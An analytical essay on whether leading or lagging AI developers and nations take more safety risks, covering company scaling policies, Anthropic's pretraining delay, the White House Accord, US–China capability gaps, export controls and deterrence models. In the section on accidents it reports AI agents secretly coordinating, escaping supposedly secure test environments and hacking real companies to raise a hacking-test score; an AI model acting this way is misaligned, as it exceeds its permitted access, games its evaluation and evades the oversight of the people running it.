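National rules also make leaders look more cautious than they would be by choice. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess it, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking abilities. Officials intervene mainly when a model is powerful enough to worry them, so a trailing company may escape these restrictions. Chinese rules require developers to test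 public chatbots for forbidden political content, which takes effort but has little to do with catastrophic accidents.

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. A company may now publish one only because the law requires it, so publication is weaker evidence of the company's own caution than it was before.

Companies with weaker models may take fewer precautions because those models are usually less dangerous. This explanation is the hardest to separate from a company's position in the race. A company whose model can't help anyone build a biological weapon has less reason to run months of tests for that ability. It would be fairer to compare how careful two companies were when their models were equally capable, even if one reached that level years later.

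OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent more than six months testing and adjusting it before release. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which was better at reasoning than GPT-4, without a comparable account of its dangers. The laggard therefore did less about safety with a model that was at least as capable. But by then millions of people had used GPT-4 for almost two years without a catastrophe, so DeepSeek had evidence about the safety of such models that OpenAI had lacked. Some of a laggard's apparent carelessness may reflect what it has learned from the leader's experience.

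### Accidents at the leading companies

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the computers of two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Nobody had told them to attack real companies. They were trying to get a higher score on a test of hacking ability, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

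According to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), it emerged in August that the agents had been secretly communicating and working together before the attack on Hugging Face. Members of Congress demanded urgent action to investigate and to prevent similar incidents.

Hiscott and colleagues write that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies.

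These incidents are evidence against any simple claim that leaders are safe. They also show that a company's safety grade doesn't measure its share of the danger. Meta or DeepSeek might have had looser controls, but only very capable agents can break into a well-defended business. This supports, but doesn't prove, Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that the hazard comes from the most advanced firm. A laggard whose agents reach the same level a few months later could have the same accident with fewer people watching.

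The agents escaped while OpenAI was testing them, before any public release. Many company safeguards apply mainly to models that customers can use. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the danger likewise begins when a competitor deploys its technology. But testing an AI agent can itself amount to a dangerous deployment.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. OpenAI was near the front both before and after the breach, so it changed its behaviour because of the breach, not because its position had changed. The American and Soviet space programmes reacted in much the same way to the fatal accidents of 1967.

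### Company rules that depend on rivals

Several companies have safety rules that depend on what their competitors do. If a company promises to be careful only while it is ahead, or only while others are careful, its official policy allows the greater risk-taking expected of laggards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. However, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer reached a dangerous level without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's contribution to the total risk would then be small.

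In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped its promise to pause regardless of what rivals did. The company argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (PC Gamer quotes both statements).

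According to Time, Anthropic's new policy committed the company to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

A promise to delay when ahead contractually commits a company to give up some of its lead, and it has the same weakness as a voluntary plan to do so. In a close race, two companies can each sincerely believe that they are not the leader, so neither has to stop. A company that wants to continue also has a reason to judge its own lead as small. The promise would have the most effect in a race with a large, obvious gap, where the leader is already under the least pressure.

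The reasoning behind the change also affects enmity. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives the example of a careful company that thinks the outcome has an 80 percent chance of being good if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only a 60 percent chance if someone else does. Stopping alone would then be a mistake, even for a company that cares only about safety. But several companies can believe this about themselves. Each would then see a rival's victory as dangerous and have a conscientious reason to keep racing.

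Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, the company may adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

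Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that it might not adopt the protections described there unless other companies adopted similar ones. Meta's framework of February 2025 reserves the strictest treatment for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, meaning one that an attacker could not carry out with existing tools. A laggard's model will rarely meet this condition, because the leader's model has usually come first. Meta can therefore restrict its models less as it falls further behind and still follow its own rules.

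These clauses have a sensible rationale, since withholding a dangerous ability from customers prevents little harm if everyone already has access to it. But they also let a capable laggard make the race more dangerous without causing an accident itself. If it releases a powerful system with weak safeguards, OpenAI can drop some of its own requirements, and Google may treat the release as a reason not to adopt some of its protections. A laggard with a weak model doesn't have this effect, because nobody needs to respond to it.

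### Anthropic's delay of pretraining

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from that month to January, partly to better protect the model's weights (the files that contain a trained model). This is the clearest recent case of a leading company giving up time for safety. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

Besides delaying pretraining of its next frontier Claude model, Anthropic moved over 100 technical employees from the teams that make its models more powerful to alignment and related work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic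 announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

Anthropic stopped its pretraining run for six weeks, but its other research continued. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates a median delay in dangerous capabilities of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. If Anthropic had been three months ahead of its nearest rival, a figure invented for illustration, that delay would have reduced its lead by about 3 percent. Stopping all progress for six weeks would have reduced it by about half.

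A safety effort can be substantial even if it slows a company only slightly. If 100 people at Anthropic worked on alignment for six weeks, they would do more than 11 years of one person's work, and the company would lose only a few days of progress. Better security could also keep a laggard from stealing the model and gaining its capabilities without learning how to control them. But the delay would give everyone else, including governments and outside researchers, at most a few more days to prepare.

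Anthropic's other commitment may slow progress more. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research to make future models more capable. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

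Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A 60-day wait, the low end of what Amodei wants the law to require, would delay it by 126 days. The delays are modest because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

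Häggström considers a 14-day wait almost absurdly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that Anthropic is six model generations away from a dangerous level of capability, in which case the waits would add up to 84 days. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to go slightly slower but ought to stop the car.

It is also hard to tell how much Anthropic sacrificed by delaying. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose the pause if it were a cover for racing ahead. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees, who could in principle settle the question.

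A third commenter suggested that Anthropic could slow down without losing much ground because Chinese companies had begun to fall behind and OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time to its own safety problems that autumn. If so, the delay fits the theory that leaders become more careful when they feel secure. But the commenter was guessing at motives, and Amodei himself gave a higher standard of safety as the reason.

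Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the wider strategy. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and uses competition for staff and customers to spread them. He asks recruits who join because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei accepts that this can work to some extent for a company that is behind, so Mowshowitz asks why Anthropic has to stay in front and speed up the whole field. The history of published frameworks gives his objection some support, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic's example when Anthropic was not the leader.

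### Public statements and the White House Accord

Companies in very different positions have said they would welcome a slower race. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that competitive pressure kept each company from slowing alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing together. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI's official position was that the world would need to pace AI development at some point. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk all voiced support for pacing after Amodei's September 2026 essay, according to Fudenberg and Koh.

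These statements are poor evidence of which companies are careful, because leaders and laggards can each favour a different kind of slowdown for selfish reasons. The leader keeps its position if every company slows equally, and critics have warned that government restrictions might mainly protect the companies already in front. Rivals can catch up if only the most advanced company slows.

Before it delayed its own training, Anthropic asked for a coordinated and verifiable way to slow down or pause (The Next Web, *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*). It plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step. He wanted slowdowns that outsiders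 could predict and verify, and he thought companies still lacked serious controls to put in place during the extra time.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the closest thing to a common rule so far. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026, agreeing to four layers of safety controls and audits. In early December, the White House gave them until the end of the month to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow by 31 January.

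The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. It also doesn't limit how fast a company may develop its models, so Gan expects the race to continue at the same speed. He estimates that even if every lab had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, the disaster risk in his scenario would fall only from 75 to 54 percent as long as the labs kept racing. With a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4 percent.

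Still, the accord treats leaders and laggards alike, unlike many of the companies' own rules. Meta and xAI had the lowest grades of the American companies in December 2025, so outside audits could change more at those two than at Anthropic or OpenAI. If capable laggards are especially dangerous, raising the minimum standard is useful even without a limit on the speed of development. But the accord doesn't cover the Chinese companies, which did not sign it.

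### Companies that fell behind or caught up

Google is one example of a company that became less cautious after falling behind. It had capable chatbots before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 but had kept them from the public, partly to protect its reputation. In January 2023, The New York Times reported on an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risks it would accept in releasing AI.

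Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public two months later. Bloomberg reported in *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) that some employees who tested Bard had begged the company not to release it, and that a senior manager had overruled her own team's risk evaluation, which found that it was not ready. The danger was false or harmful advice, which is much less serious than a shared disaster. But Google, with much the same managers and more than enough money, took a risk in 2023 that it had refused a year earlier.

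Google did not clearly return to its earlier caution after catching up with its rivals. Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place in Chatbot Arena when Google released it in March 2025, but Google published no safety report until about three weeks later, and that report was short. Google had called the release experimental, but critics, including a group of British members of parliament, accused it of breaking an international promise to be open about safety testing.

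OpenAI, by contrast, went from a long lead to a short one. Testers had about six months to examine GPT-4. By April 2025, some had only days to examine OpenAI's newest models, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025). One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. It was also releasing models more often, so each had fewer new abilities to examine. Even so, shorter testing is what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts when a lead shrinks, and it happened without OpenAI falling behind.

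xAI came from far behind. When Grok 4 reached the top of the Artificial Analysis ranking in July 2025, the company released it without a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. Six weeks later, xAI published both a report on the model and a new risk framework. One could see this as a company growing more careful once it had caught up. Public criticism is a likelier cause, as are the new European rules that took effect in August.

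Anthropic is the company whose behavior depends least on its position in the race. It had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, and held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. This was a sacrifice for a small company without a product. In February 2026, as one of the leading companies, it dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did, and nine months later it delayed its own training. Its position can't easily explain two such different decisions in the same year. Amodei said that AI progress had sped up since the summer of 2026, which convinced him that work on preventing the risks needed time to catch up.

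## The United States and China: keeping a lead or cornering a laggard

In 2026, the best Chinese AI models were roughly four to eight months behind the best American ones. Some Americans want to widen this gap to give their own developers time for safety work. Critics fear that if China saw itself losing, it would rush to deploy AI, steal American AI, or sabotage or even attack American projects.

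### The size of the gap

Most estimates of the gap come from finding an American model that a Chinese one can match and counting the months since its release. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. The research group Epoch AI has data going back to 2023. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) describes similar work by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on open-weight models (those anyone can download), the strongest of which are Chinese.

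| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 2 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, in Clark | Recent open-weight models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

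CAISI borrows its method from school exams. It gives each model an ability, a, and each task a difficulty, d, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^(d − a)). It finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On its scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so if the Chinese model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

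DeepSeek's much smaller estimate comes from a different choice of tests. On one mathematics test, its model scored 96 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 99. On a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, the scores were 44 and 78 percent. Developers can't train on a private test's questions, and CAISI chose its tests before it knew the results. CAISI is a US government agency and could be biased against a Chinese model, but Epoch AI's average is close to CAISI's estimate.

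Percentage gaps are also misleading when both countries score near the top of a test, because a lead of a few percent can then take many months to close. Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the two countries' top models at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent in October.

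Even estimates in months depend on how the lag is defined. In AISI's hacking tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored between two American models, one released in August 2025 and the other in November. It came out in April 2026, so its lag was eight months measured from the first and five measured from the second. The blogger scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth trend to each country's models and measure the distance between the trends, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* CAISI arrives at its general figure of eight months the same way. All these estimates leave out unreleased models that companies use internally.

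Estimates of computing power are older and rougher. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimates that the United States had about 75 percent of the AI supercomputer capacity in its dataset and China had 15 percent. The dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity and classified machines by location, so chips that a Chinese company rented in Malaysia or Thailand did not count as Chinese.

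Chinese models are closer to the frontier than one would expect given a five-to-one disadvantage in computing power. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, attributes this partly to American technology. He thinks China is using every available means to keep the gap to six to eight months, and is becoming more dependent on the United States as it does so.

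### The case for a wide American lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case for keeping a US lead over China in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to begin improving itself very quickly, in an "intelligence explosion", and thought researchers would need extra time during it to keep AI under control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes his argument that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead for safety work. He thought Washington could then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime.

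Amodei's essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) argued that if China could not get millions of chips, the United States and its allies might, at least for a time, be the only ones with the most powerful AI, and might turn that lead into a lasting one. This was mainly an argument about military power. He made the safety argument soon afterwards in his ChinaTalk interview, giving the example of America spending six months of a two-year lead on safety. Anthropic's *2028* later used both arguments.

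The safety argument for a lead depends on the lead being long enough. The largest US lead over China that Epoch AI has found since 2023 is 14 months, so by this measure the United States has not had a two-year lead in that period. A month of lead also does not always add the same amount of safety. If AI speeds up research, a seven-month lag may leave a rival much further behind in capability than it does today, but the leader will also have more powerful and less familiar systems to make safe.

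The leader must also be willing to use up its lead, and the national gap is misleading here because no single company has that whole lead to itself. Suppose America's best company is two months ahead of its nearest American rival and seven months ahead of China. If it stops for three months, it stays ahead of China but loses first place to its American rival. It can use the seven months only if its American rivals stop too. A wide lead over China therefore does little for safety without a rule that slows all the American companies together, and the White House Accord of September 2026 contains no such rule.

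The government could impose one, but only if it wanted to. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that the Trump administration has sought "global AI dominance" while showing little concern about whether superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would do what its makers intended. The administration has since given companies deadlines for safety teams and outside audits, so this judgment may be somewhat harsh. But officials who fear losing to China with a seven-month lead might still fear it with a lead of fourteen months.

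The last part of Aschenbrenner's plan could make the laggard more dangerous. According to the same paper, he seems to assume that China would not attack while the United States built superintelligence, and that the United States could then either intimidate China into accepting its terms or overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable losses. A Chinese official who believed this would have good reason to see losing the race as a catastrophe. The same lead would be less threatening if the leader credibly promised to share the benefits and leave the loser's government in place.

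### Theft, automated weapons and attack

A laggard that can't build the best models can try to copy them. The cheapest method is distillation, in which a developer asks a rival's model hundreds of thousands or millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The White House and all three leading American developers have accused Chinese companies of doing this on a massive scale. McGuire adds that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude.

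Distillation makes it less likely that a laggard will become careful as it catches up. A company that trains its model on the leader's answers gets much of the performance but none of the leader's internal test results, and little understanding of why the model behaves as it does. The same would be true of a government that stole a model's weights.

A country falling behind might also take risks with its nuclear weapons. If China feared that American AI could find its submarines and mobile missile launchers, it might let a computer decide when to retaliate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that such automation could appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and gives the Soviet "dead hand" as a precedent. The political scientist James Fearon, whom the paper cites, doubts that even superintelligence could overcome every countermeasure, but fear alone could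 make a government quicker to launch in a crisis.

The same paper gives several reasons to doubt that China would go to war to stop an American AI project. China's leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop the work, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed country over something that looks harmless. War would be more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way, because a country may risk nuclear war to avoid a strategic setback, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962. The race also makes Taiwan more important strategically, because the island produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

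All of these dangers grow with the laggard's fear of losing, but they require different capabilities. Distillation requires access to the leader's model and enough chips to train a copy. Sabotage requires good hackers or agents inside the rival's company. A laggard too weak to compete in AI could still have hackers and missiles, so a gap wide enough to end hasty deployment might not end the other dangers.

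### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who later became Meta's AI chief, proposed using the threat of sabotage to create stability. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, no country would try to gain dominance through superintelligence, because each would know that its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded.

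The rivals would begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run. If that failed, they could move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to physical strikes. Under the proposal, states would try to keep a strike from growing into a general war by making these steps clear in advance, building large data centres far from cities and allowing some inspection of each other's projects.

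Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the laggard could block the leader's attempt to pull away. A wide lead would then be of limited use, because trying to turn it into dominance would invite sabotage. It could also be dangerous, because the laggard would have to act before the leader could defend itself.

Whether a laggard would carry out the threat depends on its enmity and on how well sabotage works. Suppose that the leader will win safely if nobody interferes. An attack has a chance w of starting a war as bad as a shared disaster. If there is no war, it has a chance s of making the race even again. Doing nothing costs the laggard e, its enmity, while an even race costs it e/2. Attacking is better if

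e × [1 − (1 − w)(1 − s/2)] > w.

If w is 10 percent and s is 50 percent, the laggard attacks when its enmity is above about 0.31. If s is only 10 percent, the threshold rises to about 0.69. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a country that can repair the damage quickly is hard to deter. The laggard would be more willing to attack if it also expected the leader's AI to escape control, because stopping the project would then protect it from a disaster as well as a defeat.

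Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), doubt that sabotage would be reliable enough. A nuclear launch is easy to recognise, but a state may not know how close its rival is to superintelligence. A cyberattack might delay a project by only a few weeks, and the developer could move its work to other data centres. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the proposal would have to change before it met the usual conditions for deterrence. One difficulty is deciding when to act. If states wait for clear signs of an intelligence explosion, they may have no time left, but if they act earlier, they may attack a project that was no threat.

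Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered critics later that year in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that deterrence may be flawed but the alternatives are worse. States can already spy on and sabotage each other, so rejecting MAIM would not make those dangers go away. This is a good reason to agree on warnings and red lines, but a weaker reason to expect the threats to keep the peace. Nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that can survive a first strike, while MAIM relies on striking first.

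### What RAND's models assume

RAND, an American research organisation, has published two game-theoretic papers on this race. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Each country either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates and gives less attention to risk. The first to reach AGI gets a benefit, A, and the other gets a smaller benefit, B. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

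Countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore pays if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3, which makes the left side 1.6. If c is 1, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each accelerates whatever the other does, and each ends up with 5 instead of the 6 it would have had if both were cautious. If c is 2, two cautious countries have no reason to change, but a country that expects its rival to accelerate will still accelerate too, so the countries need to trust and verify each other's restraint.

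The model assumes that the cost c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, which may make racing look more attractive than it is. Under this assumption, a country that expects its rival to race can join in without adding any danger, so it always does. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the result could change if two racing countries caused more risk than one.

The countries in this model start level, so it can't show directly whether a gap is safer than a tie, but the same reasoning extends to a gap. With the numbers above and a c of 1, accelerating against a cautious rival is worthwhile only if it raises a country's chance of being first by more than 12.5 percentage points. Level countries gain 20 points. If a laggard could raise its chance only from 10 to 20 percent, and a leader only from 90 to 95, neither would be the first to accelerate. A gap would then favour restraint,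 unless the laggard had a risky option that raised its chance much more.

If the second country can easily copy the first through distillation, B rises and both have less reason to race. American measures against copying protect the lead, but in this model they also make being first more valuable. Abraham and colleagues list an advantage for the second country, and unequal payoffs more generally, as possible extensions.

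They also let the race go on for many rounds, with a probability p that nobody reaches AGI in a given round. In the simplest version, both countries can stay cautious if

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F,

where C is what each earns in a round while both are cautious and F is what a country earns by accelerating alone. With a c of 1, the term in square brackets is 0.6. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, caution has to earn only about 0.07 more per round than acceleration. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to earn 0.6 more. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. It may be hard from the start if faster progress also earns more in the meantime, as it often does for AI companies.

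The second RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds sabotage. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would produce the most economic growth by cooperating, but sabotage each other instead. Powerful new weapons and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike make the contest less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes risks that build up over time and threaten everyone, such as misuse or loss of control. In both RAND papers, a country's willingness to hold back depends heavily on how dangerous it believes AGI to be.

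### When a laggard should stop

A laggard that is certain to lose may have a selfish reason to stop racing. *Pause from Behind*, a blog post about a race to superintelligence, calls stopping in this position "losing heroically". The leader may be hurrying only because of the laggard. If the laggard stops and can prove it, the leader might slow down and make its AI safer. The laggard loses the race either way, but it is more likely to survive if it stops.

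The argument has four conditions. The laggard can't catch up at current speeds, and the leader won't slow down so much that the laggard could overtake it. The laggard would rather lose to the leader than have AI take over. Whoever reaches superintelligence first controls the world, so the laggard gains nothing by coming second. Even a small chance that the leader will respond by slowing down would help the laggard, so it doesn't need to be sure of that response.

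The leader then has reason to slow down if it can tell whether the laggard has restarted, if the laggard could not overtake it after restarting, and if no discovery during the pause is likely to change that. Racing harder or restricting the laggard's access to chips could make some of these conditions more likely, but according to the post, trying to build a lead the laggard has no hope of closing could make the world more dangerous if the laggard does not stop.

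China in 2026 did not meet the argument's conditions. A country four to eight months behind can still hope for a breakthrough or a mistake by the leader, and second-best AI would be very valuable to its economy and army. The post's author later rejected most of the argument, having come to think that progress may be too uneven for it to work and that a short pause would not be nearly enough to make superintelligence safe. Still, the post identifies a real difference between a laggard that might win and one that can't. A growing lead could eventually help the argument hold, but it would first pass through a range where the laggard still has a reason to gamble.

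### Does China fit the description of a dangerous laggard?

In Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard gambles only if its enmity is high and its existing technology gives it a good enough chance of winning. Official statements offer some evidence on enmity, though governments have reasons to overstate it and reasons to understate it.

American rhetoric about losing the AI race is often extreme. Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. *Against racing to AGI* quotes Aschenbrenner's claim that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". But the US government has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. It would be unlikely to allow sales that could help China win if it saw losing as almost as bad as extinction.

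Chinese statements are less clearly about winning. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, thinks American actors have created almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence to dominate the world. The paper finds that China doesn't obviously talk or behave as if it were in such a race, at least in public, but warns that China might join one if it came to believe the story.

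*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, a November 2026 essay from Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay is about safety, but it also bears on enmity, because an official who thinks the shared disaster could be human extinction should accept less risk to avoid defeat.

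Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, also discussed AI in Shenzhen that month. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). After an earlier summit in September, the United States had announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

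These talks suggest that neither government sees the other's success as being as bad as extinction, but they are weak evidence that either would slow down. In September, the Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described both countries as racing to build more powerful models while voicing concern about the dangers. Leaders can sincerely fear losing control of AI and still believe that their own country should be the one to build it.

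Whether China could win with what it has depends on the goal. If the goal is military dominance, its released models look too weak. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) tested whether the Chinese model Kimi K3 could exploit 41 flaws in a widely used piece of software. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the most capable models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

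A weaker model can do much better in the market. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that America's strategy of having the most advanced models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. But winning customers with a good, cheap model doesn't give China the kind of final victory that would justify risking a disaster.

A general-purpose AI system differs from the weapon in Stafford and colleagues' model. When a laggard builds a system that matches what the leader had seven months ago, the leader has already had seven months to use something similar and has not won. The laggard could therefore win only by using its system in a way that the leader has avoided, for example by putting it in charge of AI research with little supervision and hoping that it improves itself fast enough to overtake the leader.

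That gamble is the most plausible way for China to become the dangerous laggard the theory describes. It would be hard to see from outside, it could end in a loss of control that harmed everyone, and it would become more tempting as models got better at research. It would also require many chips, so the case for export controls is stronger against this gamble than against theft or sabotage.

### Export controls and caution

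The United States began restricting sales of its most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Chinese companies got around the restrictions by renting the chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences meant to limit this remote access, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the rule as part of a wider clampdown that also includes efforts by American AI companies to stop tactics Chinese developers have long relied on.

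People familiar with Moonshot's plans told The Business Times that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. If each new model is six months behind the American frontier when it appears, the company's best model is at most a year behind with releases every six months, but up to a year and a half behind with yearly releases. The controls would then widen the gap for part of the time, even if each new model was as competitive at release as before.

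Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but American defences against distillation helped to delay it, and the chip rule could push it into 2027. The company has meanwhile released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says can match models about three or four times its size. Controls can therefore slow a laggard while encouraging it to use its chips more efficiently, and it would keep those efficiency gains if the restrictions ended.

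In Stafford and colleagues' terms, fewer chips should make the laggard's technology less effective, which reduces the risk if the laggard becomes too weak to gamble. But chip controls may also make defeat look worse to China by confirming that the United States wants to hold it back, and a slight loss of effectiveness might not offset the added enmity.

None of this shows whether the controls make Chinese developers more or less careful. The delays that Moonshot and Z.ai expect are unrelated to safety and don't imply more testing. The best available evidence comes from tests of the finished models. In July, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used a public jailbreak, but refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks without an openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese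 models but much more often than American ones.

The safeguards on Kimi K3 also did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint British and American tests. Moonshot published the model's weights later that month, which let users remove its safeguards. AISI warned that the growing hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

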